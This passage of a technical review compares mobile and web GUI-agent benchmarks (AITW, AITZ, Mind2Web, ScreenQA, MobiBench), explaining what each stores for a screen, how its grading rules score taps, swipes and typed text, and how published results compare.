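An offline test can give an agent only what the dataset stored for each screen. AITW stores a screenshot but no view hierarchy, so researchers cannot use it to test an agent that needs one. Mind2Web stores nearly everything the browser received. The form of the record can change a score substantially: in one test, the same model completed 5% of phone tasks from plain screenshots and 27% from a text version of the same screens.

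| Dataset | What it stores for one screen | Tree of elements |
|---|---|---|
| AITW | Screenshot, detected text and icons, name of the open app screen, phone model, Android version | None |
| Mind2Web | Page that a browser can display again, with layout, style, network traffic and a record of the demonstration | DOM |
| AITZ | AITW's screenshot and four written annotations | None |
| ScreenQA | Rico's screenshot, and for each question the answer as a short phrase and a full sentence, with the text and position of the elements that contain it | Available in Rico; annotators used it to mark answers |

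### AITW: a picture and a list of detected items

To describe AITW's screens in text, Rawles and colleagues ran software that detects words and icons in each screenshot. The software drew a box around each detected item and labelled it with its text or one of 96 icon types, such as a magnifying glass or three dots. AITW stores these boxes with the screenshot.

The researchers left out the view hierarchy mainly because it is unreliable. Most people never use it when they operate a phone, so it is often poor or missing. It also leaves out embedded web pages and anything the app draws on a canvas, a blank area that a program fills with its own graphics. Many websites draw on a canvas too, and the DOM has no elements for what appears there. An agent that depends on the view hierarchy or the DOM would therefore work only in apps and on sites where these are good.

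The detected text contains errors. In one example screen from the AITW paper, the software split the button "Got it" into "Got" and "it". In another, it read the last letter of "Select all" as a capital I. The lists also contain stray letters such as "M" and "g", which probably come from app logos. Rawles and colleagues call this description noisy and less complete than a good tree, and they expected developers to replace it using better software. Developers can do this because the dataset includes the screenshots, but they cannot recover a view hierarchy that the researchers did not save.

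### Taps that hit no detected item

The list of detected items also limits which agents can do well on AITW. Rawles and colleagues gave the same list to two kinds of agent. One predicted coordinates, so it could tap anywhere. The other used Google's language model PaLM 2, which read the items as numbered lines of HTML and answered with the number of the item to tap.

In 33% of the standard test episodes, the demonstrator tapped at least once where the software had detected nothing. The PaLM 2 agent had no number to choose for such a tap, so it could complete at most 67% of episodes even if it always chose correctly, unless a detected item was close enough for AITW's grading rule to accept it.

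The better version of the PaLM 2 agent matched 39.6% of all reference actions, but 58% of those it was able to take. The agent that predicted coordinates matched 73.1% of all actions. Some of this difference comes from training, since the coordinate agent used the whole AITW training set and PaLM 2 was given only five examples. But a large part comes from the way the PaLM 2 agent had to answer.

The 33% may be a misprint or a loose description. If the agent matched 58% of the possible actions and 39.6% of all actions, then about 32% of all actions were impossible for it. That is hard to reconcile with only 33% of episodes containing such an action. The 33% may instead refer to actions, in which case the agent could not complete more than a third of episodes.

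### Mind2Web: pages that a browser can reopen

Deng and colleagues provide Mind2Web's pages in four formats:

- an MHTML file, a single document that contains the page's HTML and that a browser can open;
- a snapshot of the DOM, with the layout and style of the page as it appeared;
- a HAR file, which lists the network traffic and allows some replay of the visit;
- a trace file, which records everything the worker did during the demonstration.

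The average page has 1,135 elements, far more than a 2023 language model could process at a reasonable cost. The researchers' agent, MindAct, shortens each page in two stages. Simple rules first remove elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, which leaves an average of 580. In the training data, this stage kept the element the worker had used 94.7% of the time.

A small language model then scores the elements against the task and the earlier actions. It reads each element's text and attributes, along with those of its neighbours in the tree. MindAct keeps the 50 highest-scoring elements and passes them to a larger model in groups of five. The larger model can choose one element from a group or reject the whole group. MindAct then regroups the chosen elements and repeats the process until one is left.

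The correct element was among the 50 shortlisted elements at 88.9% of steps on familiar websites, 85.3% on unfamiliar websites and 85.7% in unfamiliar subject areas. At the other steps, the larger model could not choose correctly. If omissions were random, the shortlists would contain every correct element in only about 42% of average-length tasks on familiar websites. The real share is probably higher, since omissions are likely to cluster on certain sites.

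Even so, in most of MindAct's errors, the shortlist included the correct element but the larger model chose another. MindAct's best version chose the right element at 55.1% of steps on familiar websites, about 34 percentage points below the limit set by the shortlist.

MindAct reads only text and treats each page separately, so it cannot detect that a menu has opened since its last click. This limitation is in the agent rather than the dataset. Because a browser can display the stored pages, researchers can test agents that read HTML and agents that use images on the same tasks.

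### AITZ: four texts for every step

Zhang and colleagues call AITZ's annotations a *chain-of-action-thought*, after "chain of thought", in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each step has four texts, and GPT-4V received different information for each.

| Annotation | What it contains | What GPT-4V received |
|---|---|---|
| Screen description | The type of screen and its main apps or controls, mostly in 80 to 120 words | The screenshot |
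| Reasoning | Progress so far and possible next actions, mostly in 30 to 70 words | The request, earlier actions, screenshot and screen description |
| Next action | The element to tap and its location | The request, and the screenshot with the reference action marked by a blue cross |
| Result | What the action changed and why this helps, in 20 to 80 words | The request, the reference action, and the screenshots before and after it |

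GPT-4V wrote the next-action texts only for taps. Swipes, typing and other actions follow fixed templates, because their meaning is clear from the recording.

Three annotators then checked whether the texts agreed with the reference action. When the texts did not agree, the annotators corrected the action description by hand and had GPT-4V regenerate the reasoning and result. The paper's introduction also mentions human checks of the screen descriptions, but its detailed account of the procedure covers only the other three texts, so errors in the screen descriptions may be more likely to remain.

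The check also makes the reasoning poorly suited as input for an agent during a test, because it aligns the reasoning with the reference action. When Zhang and colleagues added this text to CogAgent's input, its step accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.3%, which they present as evidence that such reasoning helps. It may help, but the text can also contain hints about the reference action, and an agent on a real phone would have to write its own reasoning.

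A second experiment avoids this problem for the reasoning and next-action texts. The researchers trained Auto-UI, an agent with about a billion parameters, to produce these two texts, and included the screen description and the result of the previous action in its input.

| Annotations used to train Auto-UI | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Reasoning only | 32.7% |
| Previous result only | 48.4% |
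| Previous result, reasoning and next action | 47.7% |
| All four | 37.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from giving the agent a written description of what its previous action achieved. Auto-UI also became better at recognising when a task was finished, and its accuracy on the final stop action rose from 60.1% to 79.2%.

Adding the screen description to the other three texts lowered the step accuracy of Auto-UI, a small agent, by ten points. Zhang and colleagues call the decrease minor, which fits their goal progress score (14.5 against 13.9) but not step accuracy. They suspect that Auto-UI could not use the descriptions because it sees the screen at only 224 by 224 pixels.

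### ScreenQA: trees that did not match the picture

ScreenQA's screenshots come from Rico, which pairs each one with a view hierarchy. The collection software did not always save the two at the same moment, so some hierarchies don't match their screenshots because the screen changed in between. Hsiao and colleagues had annotators check whether the hierarchy's boxes, drawn over the screenshot, matched the main part of the screen. They found mismatches in about 13,000 of 66,000 screenshots, or about one in five.

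That judgement was difficult because a box with nothing visible under it can also belong to an element hidden behind another. The researchers removed only about 15,000 screenshots in total, so roughly 9,000 of those with mismatches must also have been among the 11,000 from apps in other languages.

Even the trees that passed this check often had no suitable element for an answer. In those cases, annotators could draw a box by hand instead of selecting an element from the tree. They used only tree elements for 51% of answers, only their own boxes for 48%, and a mixture for the remaining 0.8%. A temperature, for example, might need a number and a unit that the app displays as separate elements. Boxes from the tree also tended to include a lot of empty space around the text.

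These figures support the researchers' decision to give models only the screenshot. But fewer than half of all trees may lack the information an agent needs, since a tree may contain the right text in a box that is too large. Developers may also have improved their trees since 2017.

Removing the mismatched screens may have made ScreenQA a little easier. A screen that changes quickly, such as a page that is still loading, is more likely to have the wrong tree, so ScreenQA may contain fewer of these screens than people see on their phones. A wrong tree would not affect a model that reads only pictures, though.

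### Early comparisons of pictures and text

In *CogAgent*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the first strong evidence that an agent could do without trees. They argue that text conveys icons, diagrams and page layout poorly. On Mind2Web, their model worked from screenshots and got more steps right than Llama 2 70B, a language model almost four times its size that read shortened HTML. CogAgent scored 62.3% to Llama 2's 55.8% on familiar websites, and 54.0% to 51.6% on unfamiliar ones.

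However, the two models differed in training as well as input. CogAgent had trained on 400,000 pictures of web pages, with 140 million questions and answers about the elements in them. In a shorter experiment, Hong and colleagues kept the input the same and found that a version with this kind of training scored 54.2%, compared with 41.4% for a version without it. Training therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between pictures and HTML.

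CogAgent may also have depended on HTML indirectly. The notes to the Mind2Web results suggest that the models chose from MindAct's shortlist of 50 elements, which a text model drew up from the page's code. If CogAgent did too, a screenshot alone would not be enough to reproduce its score.

On AITW, the gap looks much larger. CogAgent matched 76.9% of reference actions from screenshots, while the smaller Llama 2 7B matched 28.4% from the list of detected text and icons. But the coordinate agent in the original AITW paper scored 73.1% with the same kind of list, on a different split of the data. So the list must contain enough information for a fairly high score, and Llama's low score must be mostly due to something else.

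Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of presenting detected elements to three commercial models, using 50 AITW episodes. Each model received the screenshot and either a written list of the elements or a second screenshot with a number drawn on each element, a method called *set-of-mark*. When the only added context was the models' earlier actions, the numbered screenshot raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. When the models also received a screen description and the results of those actions, the two formats differed by less than one point.

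### MobiBench: one model, six kinds of input

A fairer comparison keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the description of the screen. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) does this offline with 508 recorded tasks from 66 Android apps. It accepts several valid actions at each step, and a task counts as complete only if every step is right. The table shows the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed, and the share they would have completed if the final "finish" action did not count.

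| Input | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 without "finish" | Mini | Mini without "finish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, written as HTML | 27.2% | 44.9% | 5.9% | 34.1% |
| Tree, written as a list | 28.2% | 42.5% | 4.5% | 34.1% |
| Plain screenshot | 4.7% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Screenshot with detected elements marked and described | 16.1% | 30.1% | 5.5% | 29.1% |
| Plain screenshot and tree | 31.5% | 41.5% | 15.9% | 40.2% |
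| Numbered screenshot and tree | 32.7% | 43.9% | 10.6% | 43.5% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both did best with a picture and a tree together. Adding the picture to the tree raised GPT-4.1's success rate by only about five points, and this gain disappeared when the "finish" action was not counted. The picture seems to have helped GPT-4.1 mainly to see that a task was complete. GPT-4.1 mini benefited from the picture whether or not "finish" was counted.

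GPT-4.1 got 73.6% of steps right with the HTML version of the tree and 69.2% with the marked screenshot, a gap of about four points. The gap in its success rates was larger, at about eleven points (27.2% with the HTML version and 16.1% with the screenshot).

The comparison favours trees in one respect, because Im and colleagues chose only datasets that came with trees and only tasks with a stable tree at every step. It gives a good estimate of how much a tree helps when it works, but it leaves out missing and mismatched trees, which were the reason for preferring screenshots in AITW and ScreenQA.

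The very low score for plain screenshots may be partly due to the answer format rather than an inability to read the screen. The agent is instructed to identify elements by number, but the elements in a plain screenshot aren't numbered. A model trained to give coordinates could do much better with the same screenshot.

Im and colleagues also looked for the best agent they could build for screens without a tree, as in many iPhone and web apps. They gave GPT-4.1 the screenshot with written captions for its elements, and had it summarise the result of each action for use at the next step. It completed 27.0% of tasks with these summaries and 18.3% without them. Given the screenshot and a tree, it completed 42.7% with summaries and 32.7% without. A written account of earlier results therefore helped with either input, much as it had helped Auto-UI on AITZ.

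### What agents of 2026 receive

Agents in 2026 vary in the input they use. The iPhone agents that Duan and colleagues tested worked from screenshots, while Jang and colleagues ran iOSWorld both with and without the accessibility tree. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, completed twice as many iOSWorld tasks when it had the tree as well as screenshots, although the added command for opening apps may explain part of the gap.

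Neither test shows whether a tree would still help a model trained specifically to operate phones from screenshots. A fair comparison would run such a model on the same tasks with the same commands, with and without the tree. AITW and AITZ can't be used for this because they don't include trees, and Mind2Web can be used only for websites.

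## How AITW and AITZ grade taps, swipes and typing

AITW can mark a step correct even if the agent types the wrong words or swipes in the wrong direction, whereas AITZ checks both the text and the direction. The two datasets also calculate scores from correct steps differently, so the same attempt can score anywhere from 33% to 100%. On AITZ, the highest share of correct steps has risen from 53% in the original 2024 paper to 76% in 2026, though the later tests used slightly different rules.

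### A gesture as two points

AITW describes each action with up to four fields: a type, a touch point (where the finger goes down), a lift point (where it comes up) and any typed text. Rawles and colleagues call a touch and lift a "dual-point gesture" and use it for both taps and swipes. The gesture is a tap if the two points are no more than 4% of the screen apart, and a swipe otherwise. The other six action types are typing, Back, Home, Enter, and two that end the task by declaring it "complete" or "impossible".

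AITW records gestures of any length and position because some controls need them, such as sliders, rows of pictures that scroll sideways, and calendars where the user swipes from month to month. It stores each gesture as two points, which takes much less space than storing the finger's whole path.

The format doesn't record how long the finger stayed down, so a long press, which opens a menu in many apps, looks the same as a tap. It also can't represent a two-finger pinch.

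### AITW's matching rule

To grade a step, AITW's rule compares the agent's action with the reference action as follows:

1. If either action is something other than a gesture, the two match when their types are the same. Nothing else matters.
2. If both are gestures, they must both be taps or both be swipes.
3. Two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen of each other. They also match if both fall inside the box of the same detected text or icon, after the rule has enlarged that box to 240% of its size.
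4. Two swipes match if both are mainly vertical or both are mainly horizontal.

The paper does not mention how the rule treats typed text. In the released code, the function that compares two actions receives their types, their points and the boxes on the screen, but not the text. If the demonstrator typed "weather in Berlin" and the agent types "pizza", the step counts as correct.

The fourth part of the rule ignores a swipe's direction, length and position. A swipe up therefore matches a swipe down, and an agent that drags a brightness slider to 20% matches a demonstrator who dragged it to 80%, provided both movements are long enough to count as swipes. Rawles and colleagues recorded precise gestures partly because of such controls, but their grading does not use that precision.

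For taps, the code measures positions as fractions of the screen's width and height. The distance between a tap at $(x_1, y_1)$ and a tap at $(x_2, y_2)$ is

$$d = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (y_1 - y_2)^2},$$

and the taps match if $d \le 0.14$. Suppose the reference tap is at (0.50, 0.40) and the agent taps at (0.55, 0.52). The distance is 0.13, so the taps match. On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the agent's tap is 54 pixels to the right of the reference tap and 288 pixels below it. In a settings menu whose rows each take up a tenth of the screen's height, a tap on the row above or below the right one would also count.

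The enlarged boxes can accept even more distant taps. The code makes each box 2.4 times as wide and 2.4 times as high, which gives it almost six times the area. For example, a dialog might have "Cancel" and "OK" side by side, with their centres 17% of the screen's width apart. A tap on "OK" is too far from "Cancel" to match by distance. But if the word "Cancel" takes up 15% of the screen's width, its enlarged box extends 18% to either side of its centre and includes the centre of "OK". An agent that taps "OK" would then match a demonstrator who tapped "Cancel".

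Some tolerance is justified because two people who press the same button will rarely hit the same point. The detected box often surrounds only the button's text rather than the whole button, and the detection software makes mistakes. A rule that required a tap inside the original box would therefore fail many correct taps. More accurate button outlines would have allowed a stricter rule, but AITW has no view hierarchy to take them from.

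### From steps to scores

Rawles and colleagues use two scores, both from earlier work on phone tasks. If an episode has $n$ steps and the agent gets $c$ of them right, then

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{complete score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The partial score is AITW's version of step accuracy, and nearly all published AITW results use it. The complete score is a task success rate measured on recordings. Rawles and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on true success because people who watched the agent accepted some routes that differed from the demonstrator's.

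The complete score can also overstate an agent's success, because the matching rule can accept wrong actions. An agent that searches for "pizza" instead of the weather can receive a complete score of 1 on a task it would fail on a real phone.

### AITZ's stricter rule

AITZ uses AITW's recordings but sorts the actions differently. Zhang and colleagues divide AITW's gestures into clicks and scrolls. They combine Back, Home and Enter into one type, "press", and the two closing declarations into another, "stop". Typing is the fifth type. They then report two step scores:

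- *Type match* requires only the right type of action.
- *Full match* also requires the right details: the position of a click, the direction of a scroll, the typed text or the button pressed.

AITZ's full-match score follows the scoring of earlier agents, including Auto-UI. *You Only Look at Screens* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023), which introduced Auto-UI, used AITW's rule for clicks, including the 14% distance and shared boxes. AITZ is therefore probably as lenient as AITW about where a tap lands, though it is stricter about text and scrolling.

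Checking the direction adds a problem because researchers disagree on what "scroll up" means. To open the list of apps on an Android phone, the user moves a finger up from the bottom of the screen. AITZ labels this gesture "scroll up", after the movement of the finger. In their instructions to PaLM 2, Rawles and colleagues call it "scroll down", after the part of the page that comes into view. AITW's rule would accept either answer. On AITZ, an agent that learned the other convention could get every scroll wrong unless the tester converts its answers first, as Zhang and colleagues did for the two agents they tested.

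The third score, *goal progress*, measures how far the agent gets before its first mistake. It is defined as the relative position of the first error, which is ambiguous. If the first error is at step 3 of 6, the score could be 3/6 or 2/6, the share of the task completed before the error.

The published results point to the second reading. AITZ's test episodes average 9.3 steps. Under the first reading, an agent that failed every episode at step 1 would still average at least 1/9.3, or about 11%. But Zhang and colleagues report a goal progress of 6.6% for Auto-UI, which is lower than that minimum. So if the first error is at step $k$ of $n$, the score must be

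$$\text{goal progress} = \frac{k - 1}{n},$$

with 100% for an episode that has no errors.

### One episode under every score

Suppose the instruction is "play quiet jazz on YouTube" and the demonstrator took six steps:

1. Tap the YouTube icon.
2. Tap the search icon.
3. Type "quiet jazz".
4. Press Enter.
5. Tap the first video.
6. Declare the task complete.

The table shows how an agent scores if it gets every step right except step 3, where it either types "hard rock" or presses Back instead of typing.

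| Score | Types "hard rock" | Presses Back |
|---|---|---|
| AITW partial score | 100% | 83% |
| AITW complete score | 1 | 0 |
| AITZ type match | 100% | 83% |
| AITZ full match | 83% | 83% |
| AITZ goal progress | 33% | 33% |

If the agent types "hard rock" instead of "quiet jazz", it still gets a perfect score on AITW, although it would play the wrong music on a real phone. The agent can get steps 4 to 6 right because the offline test shows it the demonstrator's screens, which contain the results for "quiet jazz".

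Goal progress is the only one of these scores that depends on where the mistake occurs. If the agent pressed Back at step 1 instead, its goal progress would be 0%, and if it did so at step 6, 83%. This makes goal progress more informative about long tasks, but it can be too harsh because nothing after the first error counts. A person who pressed Back by accident would open the search box again and carry on, and a good agent might do the same in a live test.

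Type-match scores can make an agent look more capable than it is. Taps make up about 58% of the steps in AITZ's test set, so an agent that always answered "tap" without looking at the screen would score about 58%.

### AITW's first results

Rawles and colleagues split AITW into training and test data in five ways. The standard split randomly assigns 80% of episodes to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The other four test how well an agent handles things it did not see in training. The researchers tested two versions of their own agent, one that sees only the current screen and one that also receives the previous two screens and actions. The table shows average partial scores.

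| Split | What is new in the test | Agent with history | Agent without history | PaLM 2 with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing in particular | 73.1% | 68.7% | 39.6% |
| Version | Android 13 | 63.2% | 59.2% | 29.5% |
| Subject | The sentence pattern around the subject | 68.5% | 64.2% | 44.4% |
| Verb | The rest of the sentence around the verb | 70.4% | 66.4% | 41.7% |
| Domain | The app or website | 59.7% | 52.2% | 35.8% |

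History helped the agent on every split, and most of all on new apps and websites, where it added 7.5 points.

The "subject" and "verb" splits are confusingly named after the words that the researchers ignored when they grouped the instructions. For the subject split, a language model replaced the subjects with placeholders, so "add jbl flip 4 to the cart on bestbuy" and "add acer nitro to the cart on target" both became "add {subject1} to the cart on {subject2}". All instructions with this pattern went into the same part of the data. An agent tested on this pattern might therefore have seen the product and the shop in training, but not an instruction with that wording.

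For the verb split, the model left the verb blank instead. "Open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" stay together, but the two requests about the speaker and the laptop have different patterns and may end up on different sides of the split, so an agent trained on one could learn how to do the other. The 30,378 instructions produced 22,122 verb patterns, so most patterns cover one or two instructions, while the 6,111 subject patterns cover about five each. Such overlap may be why the verb split was slightly easier for the trained agents, and it makes their 70.4% weak evidence that they could handle new kinds of tasks.

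On the version split, the agent with history lost about as much on WEBSHOPPING (from 68.5% to 56.7%) as on GOOGLEAPPS (from 75.7% to 63.4%), even though a new version of Android changes Google's apps and the phone's settings but does not redesign shopping websites. Some of the loss may therefore come from other differences between the Android 13 recordings and the rest, such as the phone models or the mix of tasks.

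PaLM 2's results do not settle whether the Android 13 episodes are harder. The model was not trained on AITW's older Android versions, so Android 13 should have been no less familiar to it than the others. With five examples, it still scored ten points lower on the version split than on the standard split, which would fit with the Android 13 episodes being harder. Without examples, it scored about the same on both, 31.6% and 30.9%. Rawles and colleagues tested PaLM 2 on only 288 episodes per split, so each score is uncertain by about six points in either direction.

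The domain score is not directly comparable with the standard score, despite what the table suggests, because it averages three parts of AITW rather than all five. The paper is also inconsistent about which three. The text lists WEBSHOPPING, GENERAL and INSTALL, but the detailed results cover WEBSHOPPING, INSTALL and SINGLE.

If the detailed results are right, the agent's standard score on the same three parts is 75.4%, and it drops about 16 points on new apps and websites. If the text is right, and the score in the SINGLE row belongs to GENERAL, the standard score is 69.9% and the drop is about 10 points. Simply subtracting 59.7% from 73.1% gives a drop of 13 points. By any of these calculations, the agent did clearly worse on unfamiliar apps and websites. On WEBSHOPPING, its score fell from 68.5% to 49.6%.

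### Auto-UI and the random split

The two later AITW results that researchers cite most often are one and four points higher than the first agent's, but these gains are hard to interpret because the tests differed. Zhang and Zhang report that Auto-UI got 74% of actions right in 2023, working from the screenshot without AITW's list of detected items. CogAgent reached 76.9% later that year.

Zhang and Zhang kept AITW's tolerance for taps and its treatment of swipes, but their list of actions does not include declaring a task impossible. They report the accuracy of typed text separately, so it does not affect the 74%. They graded clicks differently for language models that choose from a list of detected elements. These models must pick the matching element, whereas Auto-UI needs only to tap close enough, so the comparison between the two kinds of agent uses two different standards.

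Auto-UI also shows how an agent can do well under AITW's rule without learning everything in the recordings. Zhang and Zhang made training easier by replacing all swipes with four fixed ones, each covering the middle 60% of the screen's height or width. Auto-UI can't drag a slider to a chosen position, but AITW's rule doesn't take off points for that.

The random split raises a larger doubt about the 74%. Each Google instruction has about 2,000 episodes, and a random split puts roughly 1,600 of them in the training set and 200 in the test set. Zhang and colleagues found that the mix of instructions was almost the same in both sets, which they call a serious data leak. An agent can score well by remembering how people carried out the same instruction in training.

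AITZ keeps one episode per instruction, so no instruction appears in both the training and test data. But it assigns episodes to the two sets at random, and many shopping instructions follow the same templates, so a test request may differ from a training request only in the product. AITW's subject split is stricter in this respect.

(Zhang and colleagues describe their split as 70% training and 30% test, but their totals of 1,998 and 506 episodes are closer to 80% and 20%. The 70% is right if one leaves out the SINGLE episodes, all of which are in the training set.)

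### AITZ's first results

Zhang and colleagues trained Auto-UI from scratch on AITZ, and it got 34.5% of steps right, less than half its score on AITW. On AITZ, Auto-UI had far fewer episodes to learn from, the test instructions were new, the test left out the short SINGLE tasks, and the grading now counted typed text and scroll direction. The results do not show how much each of these changes contributed to the lower score.

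The table shows how AITZ's written annotations affected Auto-UI and CogAgent on each type of action. Auto-UI trained with three of the four kinds of annotation, while CogAgent received only the reasoning. Readers can calculate how common each action type is from the reported percentages and the total of 4,724 test steps.

| Action | Share of steps | Auto-UI | Auto-UI with annotations | CogAgent | CogAgent with reasoning |
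|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 58% | 12.7% | 32.2% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| Swipe | 13% | 74.9% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Typing | 11% | 67.8% | 81.4% | 34.0% | 21.8% |
| Back, Home or Enter | 8% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |
| Stop | 11% | 60.1% | 74.4% | 4.8% | 24.6% |
| All steps, as reported | | 34.5% | 47.7% | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Goal progress | | 6.6% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 17.1% |

Taps account for about 11 of the 13 points that Auto-UI gained from the annotations, but it still got fewer than a third of taps right, even with the generous tolerance. CogAgent was much better at taps, which fits its higher input resolution of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels. Auto-UI was better at typing and at stopping at the right time, both of which it had learned from AITZ's training data.

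CogAgent's reported overall scores, 44.5% without the reasoning and 53.3% with it, appear to be slightly too low. The rows for each type of action add up to 45.0% and 55.9%. Counting CogAgent's correct stop actions as wrong gives exactly the reported totals. Auto-UI's totals include its correct stops, so the paper scores the two agents slightly differently.

The type match for Auto-UI has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report 73.8% for all steps, but only 44.4% for taps, which are more than half of the steps. Even if Auto-UI had chosen the right type for every swipe, button press and stop, the total could not have exceeded 65%. Perhaps the total counts taps and swipes as one type, as AITW does. In that case, an agent that always answered "gesture" would score 71%, only slightly below Auto-UI.

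Type match and full match are also easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues tested several commercial models on 50 AITW episodes, and GPT-4V did best with 73.5%. They call this figure action prediction accuracy in their paper, but action *type* prediction accuracy on the project's code page. It would be a good result for an untrained model in early 2024 if it measured full match, but much less impressive if it measured only type match.

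### Results from 2025 and 2026

AITZ has partly replaced AITW as a test. Four papers from 2026 use AITZ together with two newer sets of phone recordings, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, and none of the four reports an AITW score. *GUICrafter* still reports one, but a new AITW score is hard to compare with others unless the paper states which split and which parts of the dataset it used.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest comparison on AITZ. It introduces a toolkit that runs many open models on the same recorded tasks and scores them in the same way. The table shows some of its AITZ results.

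| Model | Type match | Full match |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 85.5% | 76.1% |
| UI-TARS-72B-SFT | 84.3% | 69.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 82.9% | 67.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 79.4% | 66.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 75.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 72.8% | 52.6% |

AgentCPM-GUI, a 2025 model for operating phones, scored highest, at 76.1%, ahead of a UI-TARS model nine times its size. All the models in the table are open, so these results do not show how well the strongest commercial models of 2026 would score.

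Qu and colleagues made one change to the scoring. They leave out a step if the model predicts an action that AITZ does not have, because they consider it unfair to mark such an action wrong. They report a result only if at least 95% of the steps remain. If 5% of AgentCPM-GUI's steps were left out, and the original rule would have marked them all wrong, its score under that rule would be 72.3% instead of 76.1%. The change is therefore too small to explain the progress since 2024, but it could affect the ranking of models with similar scores.

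A high rank on AITZ is also a poor guide to a model's rank elsewhere. Qu and colleagues tested the same models on HyperTrack, their own collection of tasks in Chinese apps, where AgentCPM-GUI had the lowest full match, 54.3%. Its type match was 82.8%, so in most of its errors it chose the right kind of action but got the details wrong.

Reasoning before each action lowered the AITZ scores of several models, including MiMo-VL. This is compatible with CogAgent's gain from AITZ's human-checked reasoning, because MiMo-VL had to write its own. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning makes models consider a wider range of actions, which helped at steps where a model was usually wrong but introduced errors at steps where it had been reliable. An offline test with a single reference action for each step may also count some of these alternatives as errors even though they would have worked.

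Training also affects AITZ scores. *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that hides most of the actions and written reasoning in a recorded episode and has the model fill them in. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 73.9% of AITZ steps right with this method, compared with 72.4% when the researchers simply mixed the same amount of training data together and 71.5% without either.

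The 71.5% is almost seven points higher than the 64.7% that Qu and colleagues measured for a model of the same name. This is probably because Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained their models further for each benchmark, while Qu and colleagues used the models as released. The new method added only 2.4 points, so comparing the 73.9% with the 64.7% would greatly overstate the method's effect.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues mark 73.9% as the best AITZ result in their comparison, which includes no AITZ score for AgentCPM-GUI. AgentCPM-GUI's score of 76.1% is higher, although the omitted steps might account for the difference.

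An agent with a full-match score of 76% is still far from completing most tasks without a mistake. By the formula $p^n$, it would get every step right in about 8% of tasks of average length in AITZ's test set. The true share is probably higher, as it was for Mind2Web and Meta-GUI, but the full-match score alone isn't enough to work out how much higher.

Few of the newer papers report a score that shows how far an agent gets through a task before it fails. Zhang, Fu and colleagues give only full match for AITZ, and *AnchorGUI* (2026), a paper on giving agents a memory of earlier attempts, gives type match and full match. *GUI-CIDER* (2026), which trains models on knowledge drawn from recorded tasks, adds a task success rate but not goal progress. The toolkit of Qu and colleagues can calculate both progress and task success, but their main comparison shows only the two step-level scores, which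 can be the same for an agent that usually fails at the first step and one that usually fails at the last.

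## How Mind2Web grades choices on a web page

Mind2Web counts a step as correct only if the agent picks an acceptable element on the page and performs exactly the right operation on it, including any typed text, which AITW's rule doesn't cover. The best model in the original 2023 paper got 52% of steps right on familiar websites and about 39% on unfamiliar ones. Newer models get about 55% to 60%, mostly on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version with screenshots and fewer tasks.

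### Four metrics

An answer in Mind2Web consists of a page element and an operation, which can be click, type or select. Typing and selecting also need a value, such as the text to enter or the menu option to choose. Deng and colleagues grade these answers with four metrics:

- *Element accuracy* is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element.
- *Operation F1* measures how far the words in the agent's operation and value overlap with those in the reference action.
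- *Step success* is the share of steps at which both the element and the operation are completely right.
- *Task success* is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from experience, spells out the calculation. If $P$ is the set of words in the agent's operation and $R$ is the set in the reference, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

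Let $e$ be 1 if the element is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The success $s$ of a step, and the success of a task with $n$ steps, are then

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e = 1 \text{ and } F_1 = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{task success} = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n.$$

One Mind2Web task is to rent a car in "Brooklyn - Central, NY" on United Airlines' website. At the second step, the demonstrator typed "Brooklyn Central" into the pick-up field. The table shows how four answers that choose the right field would score.

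| Agent's operation | Element | Operation F1 | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types "Brooklyn Central" | Right | 100% | 1 |
| Types "Brooklyn" | Right | 80% | 0 |
| Types "Boston" | Right | 40% | 0 |
| Clicks | Right | 0% | 0 |

Both words in the second answer, "type" and "Brooklyn", are in the reference, so its precision is 1. The reference has three words, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The step still fails, and so does the whole task. On the real website, "Brooklyn" might have been enough, because the demonstrator's next action was to click a suggestion for Brooklyn - Central in the list below the field. "Boston" is useless for this task but gets an F1 of 0.4 because "type" matches the reference.

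Deng and colleagues average the first three metrics within each task and then across tasks, so every task has the same weight. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task but only two right in a ten-step task. It has 4 of 12 steps right, or 33%, but its step success is the average of 100% and 20%, or 60%. An agent that does better on short tasks than on long ones therefore scores higher than it would if all steps were pooled.

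### Elements that do the same thing

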